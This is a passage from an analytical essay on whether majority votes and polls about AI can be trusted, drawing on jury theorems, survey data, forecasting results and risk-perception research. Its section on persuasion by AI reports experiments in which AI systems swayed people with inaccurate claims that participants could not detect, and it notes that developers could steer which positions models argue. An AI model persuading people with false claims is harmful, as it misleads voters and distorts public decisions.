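Some theorists think such evidence would usually be reassuring. The political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts that voters in a mass election have little reason to inform themselves, since one vote hardly ever changes the result. But he argues that a little information helps a lot when there are only two options, and that poorly informed people often choose correctly. Someone who knows one relevant fact about a candidate may do better than chance. The argument is stronger for elections between familiar parties, where a party label sums up a lot of information, than for forecasts about AI, where voters have no equally reliable label.

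David Estlund, by contrast, doubts that voters can be assumed to be more reliable than a coin toss. A person who has thought about a question may hold a false theory about it, and people who share such a theory can be wrong much more often than a coin. A visitor from 1800, for instance, would think it obviously false that a 400-tonne machine can fly, and she would do worse than chance on the question because she knows something about heavy objects. Miller's argument is right about some questions and Estlund's about others, but neither can be used to determine in advance which kind a question about AI will be.

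### What the public knows about AI

No survey directly measures p for questions about AI. Existing surveys measure how many people use AI, what they think of it, or what they know about how it works, each of which is loosely related to whether people can forecast its effects.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they do so daily. By their own account, then, about half of adults have no direct experience of the most familiar kind of AI system. These self-reports may be unreliable, since 10% were not sure whether they ever read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. On the pace of AI, 63% said it is advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace is about right and 2% said it is too slow.

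The remaining 16% said they were not sure, which is probably the survey's best clue to how people would behave in a vote on AI. If most people without much knowledge declined to answer, the rest would be better informed than the public as a whole. But 84% gave a definite answer and only 49% use chatbots, so many people must have answered without that experience. The survey does not show whether they were right, because "too quickly" is largely a judgment about values. It does suggest that a poll on AI collects many votes from people who have little basis for their answers.

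Questions with correct answers measure knowledge more directly. A Pew survey in December 2022 asked respondents to identify the use of AI in six everyday settings, such as email and online shopping, and 30% got all six right. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American policy think tank, asked adults what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. At most about a third could therefore have chosen the right description, which is that it predicts which words should come next, using patterns learned from a lot of text. Some chatbots also search the web, so the database answer is not entirely wrong, but most respondents had a mistaken picture of how the system produces its answers.

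A voter who is wrong about how AI works can still be right about what it will do. Somebody who believes in the database may forecast well if she pays attention to the right experts, just as people forecast rain without understanding clouds. Conversely, a person who knows that chatbots predict the next word may wrongly conclude that they can never do anything impressive. These surveys are good evidence that few voters can work out question A for themselves, but to estimate p, the official needs cases where people made forecasts about AI and events later showed who was right.

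### How the public's forecasts compare

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected some of these cases. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) predicted threats to humanity up to 2100 and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, but nobody will be able to score these forecasts for decades.

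In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. This happened in July 2025. Based on those forecasts, a large majority of either group would have voted no if asked whether it would happen. A larger group of equally skilled people would have been even more likely to get it wrong, so p can be close to zero on a question about AI even among people with excellent records. The official can't assume that lay voters would have done better, but these results don't show that they would have done worse.

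In June 2026 the institute published forecasts from the public, experts and superforecasters. One question was how long the best AI system's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, defines this as the length of the tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR had already measured one system at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May.

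Suppose each group had voted on whether the figure would pass 3 hours by the end of the year, with members voting according to their own forecasts. Each group's median, the middle forecast, shows how its vote would have gone.

| Group | Median forecast | Majority on "will it pass 3 hours?" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | Yes | Yes |
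| Public | 3 hours | No, or a tie | No |

The public's median forecast was exactly 3 hours, so at most half of the public can have forecast more than that, and yes could not have won. The experts' apparently clear win depends almost entirely on where the line falls. If the question had been whether the figure would reach at least 3 hours, the public would have said yes or tied, because at least half of them forecast 3 hours or more. All three groups would have voted yes if the line had been 2 hours, and no if it had been 4. Many people give forecasts in round numbers, so a large block of the public may have answered exactly 3. The medians differ by half an hour at most, and METR's estimates have margins of error far wider than the 6 minutes by which the system passed the line.

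For this question, p was at most one half among the public and above one half in the other two groups. Neither figure is strong evidence about p on the next question. Suppose the official thinks it equally likely that the public's majorities are right on 60% of AI questions or on 40% of them. After one wrong verdict, she would give the 40% rate a probability of 60%. Interviewing more people about the same question would not help her, because it would only measure the same verdict more precisely. She would need something like 150 unrelated questions to distinguish a public whose majorities are right 60% of the time from one whose majorities are right half the time.

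The case also shows how much information a yes-or-no vote discards. The public's median forecast was around 3 hours, close to the value METR measured in May. But the majority wrongly predicted that the figure would not pass 3 hours, and someone who saw only that verdict would not have known how close the median forecast was.

### Putting a range on p

The official can estimate p for her own question by collecting similar past questions. Suppose she finds 40 yes-or-no questions about AI that pollsters put to the public and that events have since settled. On average, 54% of respondents were right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. Her estimate of the average has a standard error of 20/√40, or about 3 points. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 60%, so she can't rule out that the average respondent does worse than chance.

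Variation between questions is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the average. If the share of correct answers follows a bell curve around 54% with a standard deviation of 20 points, it is above one half on only about 58% of questions. The majority of a huge electorate would be right on those questions and wrong on the rest, whereas Condorcet's formula with p = 0.54 implies that it would almost always be right. If the official knows nothing else about her question, she should multiply her odds on the majority's answer by 58/42, or about 1.4. If she had given yes a 5% chance, a majority for yes should raise that to about 7%.

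She can improve on this by choosing the old questions carefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, competence depends on the type of question, so people who are right more often than not overall may be wrong more often than not on a confusing subset. Voters' accuracy on whether AI systems will soon manage some task is a poor guide to their accuracy on whether those systems will cause a catastrophe. The official should also separately score the questions whose answer turned out to be yes, because a good average can hide a failure to foresee rare disasters.

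How well she can estimate p depends on the question. No past case resembles question A closely, so she has to rely on loosely related forecasts and should keep her range for p wide on both sides of one half. For question B she can estimate p only for the forecasts it contains, some of which have a useful track record, such as how long regulators take to decide applications. For question C she can look at towns that already have data centres and compare what residents expected of electricity bills, noise and jobs before construction with what happened. If residents were right about the noise but wrong about the jobs, she should use a different p for each.

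## Third step: look for causes that make voters err together

Even with a range for p, the official can't apply Condorcet's formula, because it also assumes that voters' errors are independent. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, because two voters who never meet may have read and believed the same false story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a story, or anything else that influences two or more votes, a common cause.

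Common causes include shared evidence, shared ways of thinking from a common language or set of concepts, and shared circumstances, such as heat or noise, that affect judgment without bearing on the question. For question A, the shared evidence might be one widely reported accident. The shared concept might be the robot with a will of its own from films, or the opposite idea that AI is only a fancy autocomplete. A shared circumstance might be a week of bad economic news, which makes respondents more pessimistic in general.

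### Why a small dependence matters

Suppose the public's shared evidence points towards the correct answer on 70% of questions like the official's, and each voter is then right with probability 0.6. On the other 30% the shared evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.4. Average competence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

If she learns that one voter got a question right, she should raise her probability that the evidence on that question was good from 70% to 78%. The chance that the next voter is right then rises from 54% to about 56%. If the first voter was wrong, it falls to about 52%. The votes are therefore not independent.

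This dependence is very hard to see. Two voters chosen at random are both right on 30.0% of questions, compared with 29.2% if they were independent, and the correlation between their votes is 0.03. But it still makes a majority vote in a large group much less reliable than Condorcet's formula implies. The table compares the formula at p = 0.54 with the true probability that the majority is correct.

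| Voters | Condorcet's formula | With shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 11 | 0.607 | 0.601 |
| 101 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| 1,001 | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| 10,001 | above 0.9999 | 0.700 |

A very large electorate, like the ideal reader in the first step, almost always gives whichever answer the shared evidence favours. However many people vote, the majority is only about as reliable as that of 43 independent voters with p = 0.54.

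### Holding the common causes fixed

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) proves a jury theorem for such cases. Its running example is a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The advisers answer without conferring. But they all read the same public data, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret the data with the same doubtful assumptions. If one adviser is wrong, the data are probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong as well.

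Dietrich and Spiekermann restore independence by holding the common causes fixed, which probability theory calls conditioning on them. This means looking only at cases in which the advisers have the same data, use the same theories and experience the same weather. Within those cases, learning that one adviser erred doesn't change the probability that another did, because the only remaining causes of error are private, such as one adviser sleeping badly or another overlooking a table.

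But this makes the competence assumption much harder to defend. Economists may be right about most yes-or-no questions in economics and still be mostly wrong about this one, given these data. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, had already described how people overlook the problem. When they defend competence, they think of court cases in general, few of which involve seriously misleading evidence. When they defend independence, they think of a single case with its particular witnesses and fingerprints. Each defence works for a different kind of probability, so the two can't be combined. The more common causes we hold fixed, the more plausible independence becomes and the less plausible it is that voters are better than chance in every case.

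Even if voters are competent on average across questions, a majority of them can be right less often than a single voter. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's counterexample, half of all questions are easy, and each voter is right on them with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each voter is right with probability 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 63% of the time. With more voters, this falls toward 50%, because the majority gets every easy question right and nearly every difficult one wrong.

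### The competence-sensitive theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's competence assumption with a weaker one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "tendency to competence". Voters' competence may fall below one half on some questions, but it must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. For example, p = 0.6 must be at least as common as p = 0.4. The official's example meets this condition because 0.6 occurs 70% of the time and 0.4 only 30%. The counterexample fails it because 0.49 occurs half the time and 0.51 never does.

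Under this assumption, and with independence once the common causes are fixed, two conclusions follow:

- The probability of a correct majority, averaged over questions, rises (or at least never falls) as the group grows.
- It approaches the share of questions on which the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it is neutral.

The first conclusion follows from the earlier formula for the gain from two extra voters. The formula contains p(1 − p), which is the same for p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, and 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for p = 0.6 and −0.2 for p = 0.4. Extra voters therefore help on a question with helpful evidence exactly as much as they hurt on one with misleading evidence. Since helpful questions are more common, extra voters improve the majority overall. In the counterexample, the gains run out almost at once because three voters at 0.99 are already right 99.97% of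 the time, while the losses at 0.49 continue over thousands of voters.

The second conclusion is that the shared evidence caps how often a majority can be right. If the evidence helps on 60% of questions, is neutral on 10% and misleads on 30%, no electorate can be right more than 65% of the time, because voters are in effect tossing coins on the neutral questions and the majority gets half of them right. Better education, like better evidence, can raise the cap by making difficult questions easier.

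The theorem preserves the growing-reliability thesis only on average over many questions. On a misleading question, a larger electorate is still more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes a tendency to competence, which the official has to justify for questions about AI. If shared evidence about a new technology were misleading more often than helpful, extra voters would make the majority worse on average, and the cap on its reliability would be below one half.

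### Whether the official can spot misleading evidence

A cap limits how much she can learn from a poll, as did her earlier doubt about whether p was 0.45 or 0.55. If the majority's chance of being right is capped at 0.70 whichever answer is correct, a large majority for yes multiplies her odds on yes by at most 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, however wide the margin.

An observer cannot settle whether voters are competent on a particular question by looking at the evidence herself, and finding out can be harder than answering the question. Dietrich gives the example of an innocent defendant who cries out "I am guilty" in court to protect the real murderer. An observer can see that nearly every judge will convict, so their competence on this case is either close to 1 or close to 0. To know which, she would have to know whether the defendant did it.

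She can still learn something by asking whether voters would have met each common cause if the correct answer had been different. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish evidential causes, which depend on the truth or are otherwise connected with it, from causes that merely influence people. A report that an AI system had helped somebody make a dangerous virus would be less likely in a world where AI systems couldn't do this, so it is evidence, though it may mislead. A successful film about a robot uprising would probably have appeared in either world. If many respondents got their opinion from the film, their votes move together for a reason unrelated to the correct answer. This check identifies the worst common causes, but it misses relevant evidence that points the wrong way, as the banks' balance sheets did in 2007.

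### Leaders and followers

Voters also influence one another before they vote, and some people have far more influence than others. In one classical model, every voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is right on 70% of questions. Each voter copies her one time in five and otherwise decides independently, with a 55% chance of being right. When the leader is right, 64% of voters are expected to be right, and when she is wrong, 44%. The majority of a large electorate therefore almost always agrees with her and is right on about 70% of questions. If voters copied nobody, the majority would almost certainly be right. In a very large electorate, the majority would still follow the leader if voters copied her only one time in ten.

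Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, modelled how this kind of dependence builds up over a campaign. A few committed leaders never change their minds. The voters start with no reliable information and repeatedly meet a randomly chosen leader or fellow voter. They usually adopt that person's view, but with some fixed probability they adopt the opposite one. After a long period, everyone except the leaders votes.

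In one of their examples, three leaders favour the correct answer and two the wrong one. If voters always copy, the formulas give each voter a 60% chance of being right and the majority of a large electorate about a 69% chance. The majority does better than an individual, which is the sort of comparison Condorcet made. But it does worse than if voters had listened only to the leaders and never to one another, because their votes would then have been independent and the majority almost certainly right.

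The result is worse if some voters react against what they hear. Suppose a voter adopts the opposite of the view they hear one time in ten. With 1,001 voters and the same five leaders, the majority is right only about 52% of the time. Without contact between voters, it would almost certainly be right. As the electorate grows, the majority becomes no better than a coin toss, however rarely voters react this way.

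Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each. When a few people had very many contacts, votes were more strongly correlated and majorities were less accurate than in random networks. Majorities were more accurate when people mostly talked to their neighbours.

Voters in the model copy opinions and never exchange reasons, so it offers the official little guidance on discussion in which people learn something, which the seventh step covers. The majority's accuracy falls to that of a coin toss only if the leaders' influence stays fixed while the electorate grows. If their influence grew in proportion to the number of voters, the majority would become more reliable again. Still, the basic situation plausibly describes question A, on which most voters have no private evidence and know the opinions of a handful of prominent people.

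### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have studied shared fears of technology since the 1970s. In work summarised in Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many characteristics, and found that the ratings mostly reduced to two factors. The first, dread, covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, with risks and benefits that fall on different people. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their harm. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they tend to think it is and the more strictly they tend to want it regulated.

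AI seems likely to rank high on both factors. Most people can't see how it works or influence how companies develop it, and its possible harms include disasters that nobody has experienced. If so, millions of respondents share a reason to rate its risks highly, whether or not those risks are actually high.

Slovic's group also found that students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet when asked how many deaths nuclear power causes in an average year, laypeople gave a very low figure. Their estimate was not wildly wrong, but by "risk" they meant something wider than expected deaths, including what might happen in a disastrous year. An official who wants a forecast should therefore ask whether an event will happen, as question A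 does, rather than how risky AI is.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, used this tradition's methods to study AI. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and viewed them more positively overall.

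Brauner and colleagues review earlier research on other technologies, which found that people who saw more risk in a technology usually saw less benefit in it. This creates a problem for question B even after the official has divided it into separate forecasts. A respondent who dislikes AI may overestimate the chance of catastrophe and also underestimate the income that a slowdown would cost. Both errors favour the slowdown, so they add up when the answers are combined.

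People's general sense of danger can also make them err together. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into groups by their views of AI's risks and benefits, starts from the observation that people who find one technological hazard threatening tend to feel the same about others. If the official's poll also asked for forecasts about hazards with well-known frequencies, such as plane crashes, she could see whether respondents overestimate danger in general. She could then correct for general fearfulness, but not for a fear of AI in particular.

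### Stories that spread and groups that disagree

Fear of a hazard can also grow because people talk about it, as Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples. A vivid story makes them express concern, others take this as a sign that the danger is real, and the growing discussion makes the story easier to recall. People with doubts may keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. Activists, companies and journalists sometimes start such cascades on purpose. A pollster may then interview a thousand worried people whose worry comes from the same event.

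Cascades can also make people too calm, if the stories that spread are reassuring. The evidence on news about AI is mixed. Brauner and colleagues review studies which found that *The New York Times* covered AI more positively than negatively over three decades, but that newspaper headlines became more negative after ChatGPT launched in 2022. One of these studies argues that experts' public statements can amplify fears of existential risk, which may owe more to those statements than to actual events. If so, a public majority on question A may largely repeat those experts' views, and it would be a mistake to count it as separate confirmation.

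Research on cultural cognition, led by the law professor Dan Kahan, suggests that common causes can also work within groups, because people more readily believe claims about risk that fit their group's values. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about, Kahan and colleagues gave some participants balanced information on its risks and benefits. Among those who received none, opinions differed little by cultural outlook. Among those who received it, people who value free enterprise and established authority saw mainly benefits, while people with more egalitarian and communal values saw mainly risks.

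If AI divides the public in this way, the errors of opposing groups partly cancel out, but the majority then depends mostly on which group is larger. Suppose that, whatever the truth, 55% of voters belong to a group whose members answer yes 70% of the time, and 45% to a group whose members answer yes 30% of the time. The expected share of yes votes is 52%, and in a poll of 1,001 people yes wins about nine times in ten, but the result contains no information about AI. These voters all answer sincerely, whereas the fourth step deals with votes that don't reflect beliefs.

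### Does disagreement with experts show that the public is wrong?

The public and experts differ widely on AI, but the gap may not be a good measure of the public's bias. In 2025 Pew Research Center published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom it identified through AI conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

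Slovic argued that such gaps don't show that laypeople are mistaken. He held that experts tend to equate risk with expected deaths, while laypeople also care about whether a risk is voluntary, whether it is fair and whether it could end in catastrophe. These are legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. On question B, this kind of gap is a difference in values, like that between Ana and Ben. Brauner and colleagues similarly found that when people judged the overall value of a scenario, experts gave less weight to its risks, relative to its benefits, than the public did. The two groups would therefore have reached different verdicts even if they had agreed on every risk and benefit.

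In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately, or even differently. The early studies had weak methods. In later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social background, which is known to affect how people see risk, so expertise might not have caused the differences in judgment.

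Their review covers studies of other hazards and concludes only that evidence is lacking, so it doesn't show that lay forecasts of AI are as good as expert ones. But it does mean that the official can't measure the public's error against expert opinion instead of outcomes. Experts may also err together for reasons of their own, which the fifth step examines.

Agreement between the public and experts is no better as a test of whether voters err together. In the same Pew comparison, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Both groups may be right, but they may also agree because they read about the same failures of regulators to control social media.

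### Which way the bias runs

Dread probably leads people to overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but unfamiliarity may lead them to underestimate what AI systems will be able to do. People are bad at predicting anything that grows by a constant factor. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a series of numbers that grew in this way and asked them to extend it, and most of the answers were far too low. Suppose the best AI system can do two-hour tasks now, and the best one four months ago could do only one-hour tasks. Somebody who expects another hour every four months will forecast five-hour tasks in a year. If the doubling continues, the best system will be able to do 16-hour tasks by then.

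The few available results fit both tendencies. Brauner and colleagues found that the public saw more risk in the scenarios than experts did, but thought them less likely to happen. In the time-horizon forecasts described in the second step, the public's median was also the lowest of the three groups, though only slightly. A respondent can easily believe both that AI is frightening and that it won't be able to do much for a long time.

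For question A the two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. Suppose that without either bias 55% of voters would answer yes if the catastrophe is coming and 45% if it is not, so the majority would be right in both cases. If dread adds ten points, the shares become 65% and 55%, and the majority votes yes either way. If slow-growth thinking takes off ten points instead, the shares become 45% and 35%, and the majority votes no either way. The yes share is still ten points higher if the catastrophe is coming but, as with the narrowly defined disaster in the first step, the official can use that difference only if she knows what share to expect in each case.

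Question C is mostly about familiar things such as noise and water, so dread is likely to matter less, except among voters who see a data centre as a symbol of AI in general.

### Persuasion by AI systems

AI systems can now influence votes directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader (typically for about 14 minutes), and rated their agreement again. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each kind of human persuader moved participants compared with a neutral conversation, and how much further AI systems moved them.

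| Human persuaders | Effect of humans | Further effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

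When thousands of canvassers talk to voters, each makes his own mistakes, and these tend to cancel out across an electorate. If a few AI systems have the same conversations, voters' errors can become less independent, because one system can repeat the same false claim to millions of people who never meet and who each experience it as a private discussion. In the opinion-leader model, the system is a leader whom many voters copy some of the time, and it raises the cap if it is well informed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

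As a rough calculation, suppose 55% of voters hold the correct answer, and an AI system argues for the wrong one with a fifth of the electorate just before the vote. In the experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system. If the same share of voters with the correct answer switched sides after talking to the system, that answer would lose 55 × 0.2 × 0.48, or about 5.3 points. Its support would fall to just under 50%, so a majority that had been almost certain to be right would be more likely wrong than right.

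Several assumptions in this calculation favour the persuader. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, the other side may use AI too, and few voters will spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot unless paid. The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the shift in votes faded at the same rate, support for the correct answer would return to about 54%. An official should therefore worry more about a poll taken during an intense campaign than about one taken a year later, unless people consult the same systems regularly.

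AI companies have an interest in the outcome of public decisions about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. Developers can also influence voters without a campaign, since a voter who asks a chatbot whether the government should slow frontier AI gets an answer that its developer has shaped. A pollster can find out how common this is by asking respondents where they got their information about the question and which source they trusted most. If 400 of 1,000 respondents name the same assistant, the official should treat those answers as closer to one opinion than to 400.

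## Fourth step: check whether votes report what voters believe

An official usually has to estimate voters' competence from quizzes and past forecasts, where people have little reason to misreport what they think. She then applies that estimate to a ballot or poll, where people may have several reasons to misreport. Because p is the probability that a vote is correct, she has estimated the wrong quantity if people's votes differ from their beliefs.

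Exams show how well majorities can do when everybody has a reason to be sincere. In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, Miller (1996) took 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates and graded the most popular answer to each question. The average student scored about 62%, while the most popular answers scored about 87% and beat the class average on every test. But each student's grade depended on his own answers, an incentive that voters lack. Landemore adds that in practice people use majority rule both to judge which option is better and to settle conflicts of interest peacefully, which she thinks might explain why it is a blunter tool than it need be.

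### How many insincere votes a majority can survive

Suppose a share s of the electorate votes sincerely, each of them being right with probability p, while everyone else votes for the wrong answer. The expected share of correct votes is s × p, which exceeds one half only if p is greater than 1/(2s).

| Sincere voters | Competence they need |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.500 |
| 90% | above 0.556 |
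| 80% | above 0.625 |
| 70% | above 0.714 |
| 60% | above 0.833 |
| 50% | no level is enough |

If each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly, a majority of 1,001 sincere voters is almost certain to be right. If 200 of them vote the wrong way regardless of what they believe, the majority is right only about 8% of the time.

That worst case is unlikely, because insincere voters seldom know the correct answer well enough to vote against it. More plausibly, a fifth of the electorate always votes yes out of loyalty to whoever proposed the measure. If the others vote correctly with probability p = 0.6, yes gets about 68% of the vote when yes is correct and 52% when no is correct. Yes wins either way, so the official learns nothing from its victory, though a victory for no would be strong evidence that no is correct. At p = 0.65 the shares are 72% and 48%, so yes wins only if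 it is correct. The threshold is p = 0.625, the figure in the table for 80% sincere voters. If the loyal fifth instead splits evenly between yes and no, its votes roughly cancel out and the others need only be better than chance.

### Voting to express a loyalty

A shopper who picks the wrong car has to drive it, but a voter who picks the wrong policy gets whatever the rest of the electorate chose. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky used this difference to argue that people vote largely to express something, such as support for a party or disgust at an industry, much as fans cheer for a team.

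Suppose a resident will lose $500 a year if her town makes the wrong choice. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* includes a vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on whether large tax-incentive districts should need voters' approval, in which 4,081 people voted. If every other voter in an election of that size were equally likely to vote either way, her ballot would decide the result about one time in 80, and voting correctly would be worth about $6 to her. The actual result was 2,710 to 1,371, and in a contest that lopsided her ballot is worth practically nothing. In a national vote with 150 million voters, even a perfect toss-up would give her one chance in 15,000 of deciding the result, worth about three cents. If she gets more than three cents' worth of satisfaction from voting with her side, she has no selfish reason to vote otherwise.

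Some votes on Question B, on slowing frontier AI, may be of this kind. President Trump has vowed to make America the "AI capital of the world", so some of his supporters may oppose a slowdown, and some of his opponents may favour one, to show which side they are on, whatever they think about the risk.

Bryan Caplan, whose attack on the miracle of aggregation came up in the second step, applied the same reasoning to beliefs. He argued that people enjoy some beliefs more than others and will hold on to a comfortable false one as long as it does them little harm, which he called rational irrationality. Someone sure that foreign goods are shoddy may check the evidence before buying a car, but has no reason to check it before voting for a tariff.

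Caplan's voter sincerely believes what he votes for, so his errors already lower p. Brennan and Lomasky's voter may know that her vote doesn't match her forecast, so the official has to treat her differently. To find out how common such voters are, a pollster could promise a randomly chosen half of the respondents money for each correct forecast. If the two halves answer differently, some of the unpaid answers were probably expressions of loyalty. This works for forecasts that events will settle next year, but not for forecasts of a catastrophe before 2040, because a prize paid in 2040 won't make anyone think harder now.

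### Voting against one's own evidence

Even voters who care only about getting the right answer may have a reason to vote against what they believe. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour). This is because a vote changes the result only when it breaks a tie, and a tie is itself evidence about which answer is right.

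The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a nine-member jury that decides by majority. One juror believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote makes a difference only if the other eight have split four to four, so she assumes they have. In that case, four competent colleagues think he is innocent. This makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit.

Whether her reasoning is sound depends on how the jurors err. If each is right 80% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or not, four votes on one side cancel four on the other, and she should follow her own opinion. But if jurors are quick to suspect people, they might recognise a guilty defendant 90% of the time and an innocent one only 60% of the time. In that case, if guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, her impression of guilt makes guilt 69% likely. A four-to-four split among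 her colleagues would be very unlikely if the defendant were guilty, since nearly all of them should have noticed. Each pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds of guilt by (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.375. Four pairs reduce the probability of guilt to about 4%, so she should vote to acquit.

If all nine jurors reason this way, they acquit unanimously even when each of them thinks the defendant is guilty. But their reasoning then fails, because each assumed that the others were voting sincerely.

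The problem is more serious when a verdict has to be unanimous. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, a 1999 survey, describes a jury of three in which each juror's private evidence is right 80% of the time and all of them want to convict if guilt is more than 70% likely. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can change the outcome only if the other two vote to convict. In that case two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt, which makes it 80% likely, so she votes to convict as well. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that under unanimity a larger jury can even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), a laboratory study of groups of three and six, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction under the unanimity rule although their own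 evidence pointed to innocence.

Mass votes on AI don't require unanimity, and according to the 1999 survey, large elections combine voters' information well unless the rule requires unanimity or something near it. Few voters work out what a tie among millions would imply, and those who do would find, as the resident with $500 at stake did, that a tie is too unlikely to be worth considering. The expressive motive helps the official here, because a voter may simply want to say what she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in a large group even a slight wish to be sincere outweighs any gain from voting strategically.

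Abstention is one kind of strategic behaviour that would improve the result. According to the 1999 survey, poorly informed voters may have good reason to abstain, so as not to add noise to the verdict of better-informed voters. The Pew survey described in the second step suggests that few people abstain on questions about AI.

### Voting for what suits the voter

Self-interest is a bigger problem for the official than strategic voting. A landowner who hopes to sell a field to a data-centre company and a neighbour who dreads the noise can agree on every fact and still vote differently, as Ana and Ben did over the slowdown.

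Miller showed in 1986 that a jury theorem can cover this case. He defines a voter's true interest as the option they would prefer if fully informed, and their competence as the probability that they vote for it. The correct outcome is the one that serves the larger group. If 60% of residents would be better off without a data centre and everyone has a 70% chance of voting for their true interest, the expected vote against it is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. With 1,001 voters, the larger group's option wins more than 99% of the time. The two groups' mistakes only partly cancel out, so the expected vote is closer than the 60–40 split in interests.

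The result can fail if the smaller group is better informed. Suppose the 40% who would gain, mostly landowners and builders, recognise their interest 90% of the time, and the 60% who would lose do so only 60% of the time. The expected vote against the data centre falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%, and the minority gets its way. Miller's general condition for the majority to win is that the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's exceeds the ratio of the smaller group's margin of competence over one half to the larger's. Here the first ratio is 1.5 and the second is 0.4/0.1, or 4. If the larger group's competence rose to 80%, the second ratio would drop to 1.33 and the majority would win with 52%.

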